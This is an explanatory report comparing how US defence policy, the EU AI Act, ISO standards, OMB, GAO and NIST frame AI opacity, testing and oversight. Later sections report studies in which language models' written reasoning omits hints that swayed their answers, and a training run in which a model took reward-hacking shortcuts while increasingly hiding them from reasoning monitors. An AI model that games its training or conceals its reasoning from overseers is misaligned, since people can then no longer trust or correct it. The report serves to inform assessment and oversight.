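In the older guidance, DAGR's sustainability factor is vulnerable to removal because it includes climate change and social equity, which fit poorly with the administration's priorities. The "equitable" principle may be easier to keep, since unintended bias also makes a targeting system less accurate.

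Congress has added requirements that the board cannot waive. According to Courtney, the defence authorisation act of December 2025 requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. The January memorandum treats two of these as obstacles or leaves them out.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, President Trump's directive of 5 June 2026, also gives testing more weight. It requires national-security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. "Controllable" means people can monitor and correct a system, which is close to oversight. "Steerable" means they can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. None of the four terms requires anyone to understand how the system works, so the memorandum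 has no term for opacity equivalent to "traceable".

The directive fills one of the gaps CSET identified by defining robustness to include performance outside the intended conditions, whereas the department's "reliable" covers testing only within defined uses. The directive's definition of reliability almost matches NIST's, but it omits the words about a given period of time, which covered the slow decline from 99.99% to 98%.

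### The arguments over the new strategy

The department's main reason for the change is competition. In the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Hegseth considers many existing procedures remnants of older technology and ways of fighting. He argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

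The earlier guidance was also meant to increase speed. GAO notes that the 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed adoption by overcoming people's hesitancy, and in DAGR the department denies that Responsible AI impedes soldiers. The disagreement is over whether safeguards save more time, by making people willing to use a system, than they take. Hegseth provides no estimate of either risk, and his ranking is unlikely to hold for every system. A month's delay and most mistakes would do little harm with a model that drafts routine letters, but either could lead to deaths with a system that picks targets. DAGR lets the person deciding on each system weigh delay against mistakes, which suits such different cases better than a general rule.

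Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticises the memorandum for omitting the ethical use of AI. It also counts "responsible AI" and ethics among the blockers, but Hegseth's list contains neither. Its concern about "any lawful use" is stronger, because that wording holds AI only to the legal standard for force in general, while earlier policy favoured meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Hegseth did not withdraw that preference, so commanders could disagree about what it still requires.

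Other critics doubt that the department can measure objectivity. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepted in the institute's *Tech leader* that the military needs factually accurate outputs, but said the requirement mixes this need with "political positioning". He asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an enemy's intentions. A benchmark can check a model's answer about a missile's range against a known figure, but there may be no known answer about whether a general intends to fire it.

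The department has since given its buyers more guidance. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates it issued in October to carry out a 2025 presidential order on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in language models. The order requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which partly answers Dalton's question. Compliance is mandatory, unlike the use of DAGR. Buyers must obtain enough information from a contractor to judge whether a model complies, but according to the guidance, contractors further from the original developer will generally have less to give. Opacity is therefore an obstacle to the new requirement, as it was to the old principles.

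Suppliers' restrictions became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the department use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Hegseth replied that only the department could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers the dispute one cause of the June directive, which bars any company from being able to disable a system that troops depend on. Klare still regards the directive as a move towards caution because it requires testing and bans unlawful surveillance.

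*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, dismisses the directive's language on constitutional rights as "lip service". Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, was more favourable in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen wrote that the directive requires speed and safeguards together, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for both. But the directive does not settle whether the supplier, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what counts as a lawful use. Nguyen thinks Congress should decide, and could write the limits on surveillance and the revised rules on autonomous weapons into law.

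## Do other published frameworks use the same groupings?

None of five other widely used documents gives opacity, testing and oversight separate headings. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, with one article on transparency and another on human oversight, but it puts the duty to test under risk management.

The AI Act is binding law. The other four documents are two international standards and two pieces of US federal guidance:

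- ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them.
- ISO/IEC 23894 adapts a general standard on risk management to AI.
- Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told federal agencies in April 2025 what to do before they use "high-impact" AI.
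- GAO's accountability framework of June 2021 helps auditors and managers examine AI in government.

These documents sort different things, which explains much of the difference in their headings.

| Document | What it sorts | Heading for opacity? | Heading for testing? | Heading for oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, risk tiers | Uses of AI | Only for undisclosed AI | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk requirements | Duties | Yes, Article 13 | No, part of Article 9 | Yes, Article 14 |
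| ISO/IEC 42001 | Controls on an organisation's work | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Steps in managing risk | No | No | No |
| OMB memorandum | Uses of AI, then duties | No | Yes | Yes |
| GAO framework | Management practices | No, under governance | No, mostly under performance | No, under performance |

### Transparency and oversight in the AI Act

The Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market. The organisation that uses it is the deployer. If a bank buys its loan model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

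*Article 13*, the transparency duty in the European Commission's official online text, requires a system to be clear enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. The article is about the bank's understanding of the model, while Article 86 covers explanations for a refused applicant.

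The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people supervising it can:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too readily
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

The two articles have separate headings, but their contents overlap. A supervisor who cannot interpret an output has little basis for overruling it, so opacity weakens oversight. The instructions that Article 13 requires must also state the accuracy the provider found in testing and describe the oversight measures, so a bank could find evidence about all three groups in one manual.

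A framework can include a heading for oversight without specifying how oversight should work. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for large language models and found that writers often call for human oversight without stating who should review the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers evidence and authority, but it specifies the number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work, where a wrong match could lead to someone being detained.

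### Why testing seldom has its own heading

The Act's closest heading to testing is *Article 15*, "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", which mostly sets results for a system to achieve. The system must perform consistently throughout its life, cope with errors and resist attacks, including tampering with its training data. Providers must declare its accuracy, and the European Commission must encourage better ways to measure it.

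The European Commission's *Article 9* places the duty to test under risk management. Providers must test a high-risk system before selling it, against measures and thresholds they set in advance. For example, if a provider decides that a system for finding urgent hospital scans may miss at most 2% of them, and it misses 3% in testing, the provider cannot raise the limit to pass it. But the provider chooses the original limit, and the article requires only that it suit the system's purpose.

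These tests must also show that the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk AI, including those on transparency and oversight. The Act therefore uses testing to check what falls under the other headings, much like the NIST framework.

GAO treats testing similarly. Its four headings are governance, data, performance and monitoring. Most of the work of assessing a system comes under performance, as does human supervision, while transparency comes under governance. GAO's "monitoring" mainly means checking over time that a system still works and is still needed. This differs from oversight, because an agency could monitor a system regularly without giving anyone the power to overrule it.

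OMB's memorandum has a heading for pre-deployment testing, the first of its seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, which also include human oversight. Opacity has no heading, although agencies must complete an impact assessment and offer people a way to appeal, and both are difficult when nobody understands the system. The practices are tasks for agencies, and testing is easier to assign as a task than reducing opacity.

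The ISO standards group their material by the organisation's own work. According to Dhiman, ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls, or specific measures, grouped under nine objectives. The objectives cover areas such as policies, data and the system life cycle. A separate annex lists sources of risk, including a lack of explainability. ISO/IEC 23894 follows the stages of risk management, which the *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* lists as identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. An organisation can apply those stages to any risk, so their names don't indicate which risks to look for.

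Oversight appears more often in lists of duties than in lists of risks. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, names the risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and a lack of transparency. It does not mention poor oversight, even though the Act devotes an article to human oversight. NIST's Appendix B also leaves it out. Both documents seem to omit it because they treat oversight as a remedy for risks. NIST's later profile for generative AI is a partial exception, because it lists over-reliance on a system.

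### Why the EU's risk tiers are a different kind of classification

The Act also divides AI into four tiers. The *Overview* gives examples of each:

- unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, which the Act bans
- high risk, such as hiring and credit decisions
- limited risk, such as chatbots and deepfakes, which require disclosure
- minimal or no risk, such as spam filters.

The tiers rank uses of AI by how strictly the law treats them, whereas a list of risk types names things that can go wrong. Similarly, a food inspector might rank hospital kitchens above sandwich shops and visit them more often, because hospital patients are more vulnerable, but the inspector still needs a list of dangers to look for on each visit.

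According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system's tier depends on its intended purpose as specified by the provider. The same text-sorting model could be minimal-risk as a spam filter and high-risk as a tool for screening job applications. The spam filter could belong in the lowest tier even if it were opaque, poorly tested and unsupervised, because losing an email rarely does serious harm.

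The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* describes one tier as systems posing "transparency risks". The duties for this tier are mainly about telling people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. This is different from addressing opacity, since people can be told that they are talking to a chatbot even if no one knows how it produces its answers.

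Critics say the tiers take too little account of measured harm. Dhiman points out that a system can be high-risk in law even when an assessment in context finds only a modest risk, and that the reverse can also happen. A bank's loan model would remain high-risk even if the bank cut its wrongful refusals from 200 a year to 2. But there are practical reasons for a fixed list. Providers need to know their duties before they have a finished system to measure, and a tier based on measurements would depend heavily on the provider's own tests.

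Canada uses a questionnaire to classify automated systems. Before automating a decision about people, a federal project team answers 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, according to the *Overview*, and the answers place the system in one of four levels. A system at the top level needs outside review, plain-language explanations and a way for a person to override it. The questionnaire takes more account of the particular system than a list of uses does, but it relies on the team to answer accurately.

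OMB also ranks uses before it imposes duties. Its 2024 memorandum had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, and its 2025 memorandum merged them into "high-impact". The label applies when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Depending on how "principal basis" is interpreted, an agency that described a fraud score as one consideration among several might avoid the duties, even if its staff nearly always followed the score.

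### When the EU duties apply

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15. The main dates are now:

- 2 February 2025: the original bans took effect
- 2 August 2025: duties began for general-purpose models, such as large language models
- 2 August 2026: most other rules took effect, including the disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes
- 2 December 2026: new bans took effect on AI for making sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material
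- 2 December 2027: high-risk duties begin for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit
- 2 August 2028: high-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Chaturvedi and colleagues give the original start date for the high-risk duties, August 2026. The European Union replaced that date in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026.

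Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, and further copies of them, are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using a loan model from 2027 for years without the model having to meet Article 13 or 14. How long such exemptions last in practice will depend on whether regulators treat retraining on new data as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

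### Matching one framework to another

An organisation that follows several frameworks may want to avoid repeating work. Consultants and NIST have published "crosswalks", which match the parts of one framework to those of another. In August 2026, Dhiman tried to reconcile ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU Act in a single scheme.

Dhiman worked alone from published documents, extracting their main concepts, matching them and grouping the results. The scheme compares the three frameworks on five "layers", such as their purpose and idea of risk, and then matches their contents in eight subject areas. Dhiman illustrated it with a hospital system and a credit-scoring system but did not try it in an organisation.

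The main result is that one set of controls and evidence could serve all three frameworks, as long as the organisation records the conclusion on risk under each framework separately. Transparency and human oversight each have a subject area, but testing again does not. An earlier crosswalk for transport systems also had eight areas. Dhiman says the new eight were derived independently but cites the earlier work to support them, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

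Article 15 matches NIST's "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient" fairly closely. All of them describe qualities of a system, and the same test results could be evidence under both the Act and the AI RMF. For example, testers could measure how often the hospital system misses an urgent scan and whether an attacker can make it miss more. The match is not perfect, since "safe" also covers harm to property and the environment.

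Articles 11 to 13 correspond only loosely to ISO's "Statement of Applicability". The statement lists which of the standard's controls an organisation has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out. An auditor could learn from it that the software company has a rule about documentation. But Article 13 is meant to help a loan officer interpret a refusal, and the statement cannot be used for that.

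The mappings can help readers find related material, but they are too loose to prove compliance. Several ISO entries give only a broad set of controls, such as "Annex A oversight controls", so a reader cannot tell which control is supposed to match the law.

Dhiman's hospital example shows how a loose match can mislead. The system decides which scans a radiologist should look at first. Dhiman treats Article 14 as satisfied because the radiologist still makes the decisions. But if the system puts an urgent scan at the bottom of the queue, the radiologist may not see it for hours, and a correct diagnosis by then cannot undo the delay. Proper oversight would also need a way to notice mistakes in the queue order.

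Dhiman warns against treating an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the EU AI Act. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, while the Act's high-risk duties apply to each system. Only the European standards written for the Act give a provider a legal presumption of compliance, and most of those are still in development. A bank that buys a certified company's loan model therefore still has to ask for evidence about the model itself.

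## What do the frameworks count as an opacity risk?

NIST uses "inscrutability" to mean opacity that makes risk harder to measure, and it lists three possible sources. People may be unable to explain or interpret the system, its developer or user may have disclosed or recorded too little about it, or the system may have "inherent uncertainties". NIST does not define that last phrase, but it probably includes chance. For example, if two loan applicants have identical records but only one loses a job and fails to repay, even someone who understood every detail of the bank's model could not have predicted from the records which one would repay.

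Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* (2016) covers systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring. It divides opacity differently, into three forms: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine learning.

| Why people cannot understand the system | On NIST's list? | On Burrell's list? | What might help |
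|---|---|---|---|
| The method is too large or complex | Yes | Yes | A simpler model, or tools for analysing it |
| The developer keeps information secret | Yes, as a lack of transparency | Yes | Disclosure required by contract or law |
| Nobody recorded the information | Yes | No | Better records, started during development |
| The reader lacks the expertise | No | Yes | Training, or a plainer description |
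| The outcome depends partly on chance | Probably | No | An estimate of the uncertainty |

NIST's three sources of inscrutability leave out expertise. This omission matters because a model can be clear to its developer but baffling to the loan officer who uses it. NIST recommends elsewhere that descriptions suit the user's role, knowledge and skill. But an assessor who worked only from the three sources could confirm that the documentation is complete without asking whether the loan officers understand it.

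Organisations can also easily choose the wrong remedy for opacity. If a bank publishes its model's code, the code is no longer secret, but publishing it doesn't help an applicant who cannot read code. It may not help an expert much either if the model's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from data.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

NIST distinguishes between transparency, which can show what happened in the system; explainability, which can show how the system made a decision; and interpretability, which can show why it made that decision and what the output means to the user.

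Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a score of 580, and the bank refuses the loan. The decision could have any one of these properties without the others:

- Transparency alone: the bank publishes the data the model learned from, the name of the manager who approved it, and all 50 million numbers inside it. Anyone can look at them, but nobody can work out how they turn an application into 580, or what 580 means.
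- Explainability alone: the model is a short formula, and the supplier's engineers can recalculate the score by hand. The supplier keeps the formula secret, and nobody has established what a score of 580 implies about repayment.
- Interpretability alone: the supplier keeps an opaque model secret but tells the loan officer that 12 in 100 applicants with this score fail to repay. The bank's limit is 10 in 100, so the officer knows what the score means and why it led to a refusal.

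In the last case, the officer still cannot tell the applicant why the model produced 580 rather than 640. NIST uses "interpretability" for both the meaning of an output and the reason behind it, and here the officer has only the meaning. A supplier that calls its model interpretable could mean either. Machine-learning researchers often use the word in a third sense, for the study of a model's inner workings, which NIST would call explainability.

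### What opacity hides from an assessor

Opacity can hide whether a system is fair. An assessor might want to know whether the loan model treats applicants differently because of their postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity. If the model is a short formula, the assessor can see whether it includes postcode by reading it.

If the model is opaque, the assessor has to submit invented applications and compare the results. A form with only 20 yes-or-no questions allows 1,048,576 different applications. The assessor can test a sample, but the model may treat people unfairly only for combinations of answers outside that sample. The assessor also has to start again when the supplier updates the model.

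A report that "no unfairness was found" could mean that the model is fair or that the search was too limited. Organisations following the AI RMF should document any risks and characteristics they will not or cannot measure. For an opaque loan model, "not determined" may be the most accurate entry under fairness.

### The documents an organisation should produce

Three of the recommended outcomes in the AI RMF deal directly with opacity. NIST asks organisations to:

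- document the limits of the system's knowledge, and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help them make decisions (Map 2.2)
- examine and document the risks associated with transparency and accountability (Measure 2.8)
- explain, validate and document the model, and interpret its output in context (Measure 2.9).

NIST does not prescribe a format or level of detail for any of these. It suggests keeping records of where training data came from, and it wants organisations to consider more transparency when life or liberty is at stake. It also accepts that disclosure takes resources and that companies need to protect proprietary information.

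Measure 2.9 calls for the organisation to validate the model but does not mention validating the explanation. A bank could formally meet the outcome by producing a clear account of how its model makes decisions, without anyone having checked that the account is true.

The Defense Department's "traceable" principle also covers what staff understand, so an assessor can question the operators, which makes paperwork alone less likely to satisfy it. But CSET observed that the department's 2021 memorandum on the principles mentions interpretability only briefly, so the assessor might not think to ask what a particular output means.

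A common document for large AI models is the model card. Google traces the idea to a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which proposed "nutrition labels" for AI models. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the cards provide essential information such as known limitations, measures to reduce risk, and safety performance. However, a card can show how often a model makes mistakes without explaining any particular mistake.

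A model card also has to be available by the time companies adopt the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published that model's card weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert called the card "meager". Any company that adopted the model on its first day did so without the card.

In a report to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, Google described a risk map based on industry guidelines such as the AI RMF. Google uses the map to decide which risks matter most for a particular launch. The map gives "unclear provenance" and "lack of explainability" as examples of transparency and accountability risks. Addressing unclear provenance requires records of where something came from, while addressing a lack of explainability requires an account of how the model operates.

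### Buying a model from someone else

An organisation that buys a model can do only some of this itself. NIST recommends that buyers adopt policies on third-party risks, monitor the pre-trained models they use, and prepare for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers. A bank can do all of that without seeing inside the model, but it usually needs the supplier's help to explain the model. NIST warns that a supplier may not be open about how it measured the risks, and may accept more risk than the buyer would.

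*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclose about their main foundation models, which are large models that other organisations build on. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria, and the index also covered several companies for the first time. Some of the decline is real, though. Wan and colleagues point out that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for training in 2024 but withheld both in 2025.

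Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release. They were more willing to publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the test questions can score well on them without doing as well on new ones, so a buyer may be unable to tell how reliable a published score is.

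Being able to download a model doesn't solve this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their flagship models, yet Wan and colleagues gave the three companies an average score of only 30. The bank could test such a model on its own computers as much as it liked and still not know what data the model was trained on.

Suppliers that sell mainly to businesses disclose more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four such companies about five times as many points as the others on questions about data, labour and computing. Perhaps business customers insist on the information. The index measures only public disclosure, and a large bank might obtain more under a confidential contract. A small credit union has less bargaining power and would probably have to rely on what the supplier publishes.

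### Does an explanation reduce the risk?

NIST says its advice on explanations assumes that "perceptions of negative risk" come from people's inability to make sense of a system's output. But an explanation can change how people perceive a risk without changing the risk. It might reassure a loan officer about a model that is just as likely to be wrong as before. An explanation reduces the risk itself only if it is true and somebody uses it well, and using it well is a matter of oversight.

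The explanation of a short formula is the calculation itself, so the two can hardly differ. Large language models are harder to explain. Many generate written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and developers check it for errors and misconduct.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines such reasoning as faithful if the information in the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. Suppose a loan file contains a broker's note saying "I expect you'll refuse this one". The model refuses, and its reasoning discusses only the applicant's debts. If the model would have approved the file without the note, the reasoning is unfaithful, even if everything in it about the debts is correct.

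In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 openly available models. Young added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% of these cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

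Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be explained by the classification method. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did, so a buyer cannot assume a larger model gives more honest explanations.

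Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a loan officer who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the broker's note.

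Even when the reasoning does affect the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by its "advantage":

advantage = Q − V

V is the probability that the model will reach its eventual answer if it continues from just before the step, and Q is the same probability just after the step. Both were estimated by restarting the model 50 times from each point and counting how often it arrived at that answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model questioned its earlier work looked equally important, but one had no effect, while the other raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

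They then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Special training helped a great deal when the original answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. In many cases the reasoning had little to contribute. When one small model used its longer "thinking" mode, 61% of its responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, up from 24% without it. These experiments covered models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so the figures may differ for the much larger models companies now use.

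Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. During training, a model may learn to take shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also mistakenly affected the written reasoning.

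Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results, which show that shortcut-related language in the reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

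An assessor who judged this model by its reasoning alone would have concluded that it cheated far less than it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Buyers who plan to rely on a model's reasoning should therefore ask whether the supplier rewarded or penalised that reasoning during training. This question falls under NIST's idea of transparency, which covers how a developer trained the model.

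### When a partial explanation is still useful

At the end of Google's training run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Baker and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, argue that reasoning can be very useful for monitoring even if it does not perfectly match the computation behind it, as long as it gives some warning of behaviour that matters for safety.

How much warning the model's reasoning gives depends on how often it mentions what swayed the decision. Suppose the broker's note sways 20 of every 100 loan decisions, and the reasoning mentions the note only in decisions it swayed. If the reasoning mentions the note in 40% of those 20 decisions, the bank catches 8 and misses 12, so 13% of the 92 decisions that seem clean were swayed. If the rate is 90%, the bank catches 18 and misses 2, so only about 2% of the 82 that seem clean were swayed. A mention is strong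 evidence of a problem at either rate, but the absence of a mention is reassuring only at the higher rate.

The rate may also be higher where it matters more. Cornish and Rogers, also cited by Young, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. They tested one model on 445 logic puzzles, so this is only a hopeful sign. Some evidence also suggests that written reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Du and colleagues found that responses to the hardest mathematics problems almost always contained at least one step that changed the likely answer, while responses to easy problems contained fewer such steps. A model may be able to approve a simple loan without using its written reasoning, but it would find it harder to plan a long and complicated fraud without it.

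Partial explanations are much less useful to the person affected by a decision. The bank can benefit from a warning system that catches 8 bad decisions out of 20, because it would otherwise catch none. But an applicant needs the real reason for one refusal. If the bank blames the applicant's debts when the broker's note was the cause, the applicant could spend a year paying off the debts and be refused again.

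## What do the frameworks count as a testing risk?

An organisation that cannot see inside an AI system can still run it on examples and count its mistakes. NIST calls this work test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Roughly, testing means running the system and recording what happens, and evaluation means judging whether the results are good enough. Verification checks the system against its written requirements, while validation checks that it suits its intended use. A hospital system that flags urgent scans could meet a written requirement to answer within ten seconds and still fail validation because it misses strokes.

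The testing risks in the frameworks are reasons testing may miss a serious fault or give a result that no longer holds once people rely on the system.

### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Suppose a shop's website must charge £4 to deliver parcels of up to 5 kg and £9 for heavier ones. That rule is a complete specification. A tester can try parcels just below, at and just above 5 kg, and read the code to confirm that nothing else affects the price. Tests that pass should keep passing until a programmer changes something. The hospital's system is different because it learned from old scans that doctors had labelled.

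Nobody can write a complete rule for what makes a scan urgent, so the hospital has to compare the system's answers with doctors' judgements, and doctors sometimes disagree. NIST warns in Appendix B that the "ground truth" (the correct answers) may not exist or may not be available. In its section on risk measurement, NIST adds that poorly defined failures are difficult to measure. It also calls for a human baseline when a system supports or replaces human work, but says this is hard to establish because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. For example, radiologists and the system could each miss 2% of urgent scans but miss different ones.

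The possible inputs are also too varied to list. A 20-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10<sup>80</sup> forms, though most are nonsense, and a scan can vary in far more ways. Nobody tests every parcel weight either, but a tester can see in the shop's code that all parcels under 5 kg get the same treatment, so one test can stand for many. A model has no such visible boundary, and it may treat two scans differently that look alike to a doctor. This is one reason for the difficulty in "determining what to test" that Appendix B lists. NIST attributes that difficulty to the lack of the controls that govern traditional code.

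A system's behaviour, or the quality of its answers, can change after testing, so test results can become out of date. Appendix B says that AI may need more frequent maintenance because of "data, model, or concept drift". Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as when the hospital buys a new scanner. Concept drift is a change in the right answer, such as when a new treatment makes a previously untreatable condition urgent. Model drift usually means a decline in the model's performance over time. A supplier can also change the model suddenly with an update. NIST's section on measurement adds that some risks are latent at first and grow as a system adapts.

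NIST also says that laboratory measurements "may differ from risks that emerge in operational, real-world settings". For example, testers may use sharp, complete scans, but patients on a ward move and blur the picture. The system can also change how people work, which a test of the model alone cannot detect. If radiologists start leaving unflagged scans until the next day, a missed stroke becomes more dangerous than it was before the hospital bought the system.

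Even with realistic scans, testers can choose a misleading measure. If 2% of scans are urgent, a system that never flags anything is 98% accurate but misses every urgent scan. The hospital needs to know the share of urgent scans that the system misses. NIST cautions that measures can be oversimplified or gamed, and can fail to reflect differences between the groups a system affects.

### How much a clean test result can show

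The AI RMF does not say how many tests are enough, but a short calculation gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose testers show the system 300 urgent scans and it flags all of them. If its true miss rate is p and each scan is an independent trial, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. Setting that probability at 5% gives the usual upper limit on the miss rate:

(1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

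The testers can say with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than about 1% of urgent scans, because a system that missed 1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time. The system may still miss some urgent scans.

For small miss rates, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials without a miss. To show that the system misses no more than 1 urgent scan in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a miss. A hospital that sees ten urgent scans a day could collect 300 in a month, but would need more than eight years to collect 30,000.

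A single miss in the 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. To bring it back down to 1%, the testers would need 473 trials in total with only that one miss.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 scans are 30 scans from each of ten patients, and the system either recognises a patient's condition in every scan or misses it in all of them, the testers have only ten independent trials. Ten trials without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

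The 1% and 1-in-10,000 limits hold only if the test scans resemble those in real use. Suppose the system never misses an urgent scan from the hospital's fixed scanners but misses 20% of those from portable ones. If the testers use only scans from fixed scanners, the system will pass all 300 trials, or all 30,000. If 30% of urgent scans on the wards come from portable scanners, the system will miss 6% of all urgent scans, which is six times the 1% limit and 600 times the 1-in-10,000 limit. Further tests on scans from fixed scanners would increase the hospital's confidence in the system but would not make it safer.

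NIST says organisations should always pair accuracy figures with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. It also suggests breaking down the results for different parts of the data. A breakdown by type of scanner would have shown that the testers had used no portable scans.

When a failure is rare and severe, an organisation may never be able to run enough realistic trials. It then has to rely partly on other measures, such as simulation or a design that limits the harm from a failure. The AI RMF calls for evidence that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond its knowledge limits. For example, the hospital's system could send any scan from an unfamiliar machine to a radiologist.

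### Testing at each stage of a system's life

NIST spreads TEVV over the whole life of a system. The hospital examples in this table are illustrations.

| Stage | Main TEVV tasks | A question for the hospital's system |
|---|---|---|
| Design, planning and data | Check the assumptions behind the design, the data and the measurements | Do the labelled scans come from patients like ours? |
| Development | Validate and assess the model | How many urgent scans does it miss among those it did not learn from? |
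| Deployment | Validate the whole system in its setting, including users' experience and legal compliance | Do the flags reach a radiologist in time? |
| Operation | Monitor and update it, track errors, look for emergent behaviour, and respond to complaints | Does it miss more urgent scans since we bought the new scanner? |

If the hospital buys the system, the supplier will have done most of the work in the first two stages. The hospital can ask for the results, but it has to do much of the later testing itself, because only it has access to the scanners, staff and patients the system will be used with. An organisation that stops testing after development will know little about how the system performs in use.

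Under the AI RMF's Measure function, organisations should record their test sets, metrics and tools. They should demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development. They should also check whether their tests are effective. A hospital, for example, could review each serious error on the wards and ask whether earlier tests should have caught it. Under the Manage function, organisations then decide whether to proceed with development or deployment.

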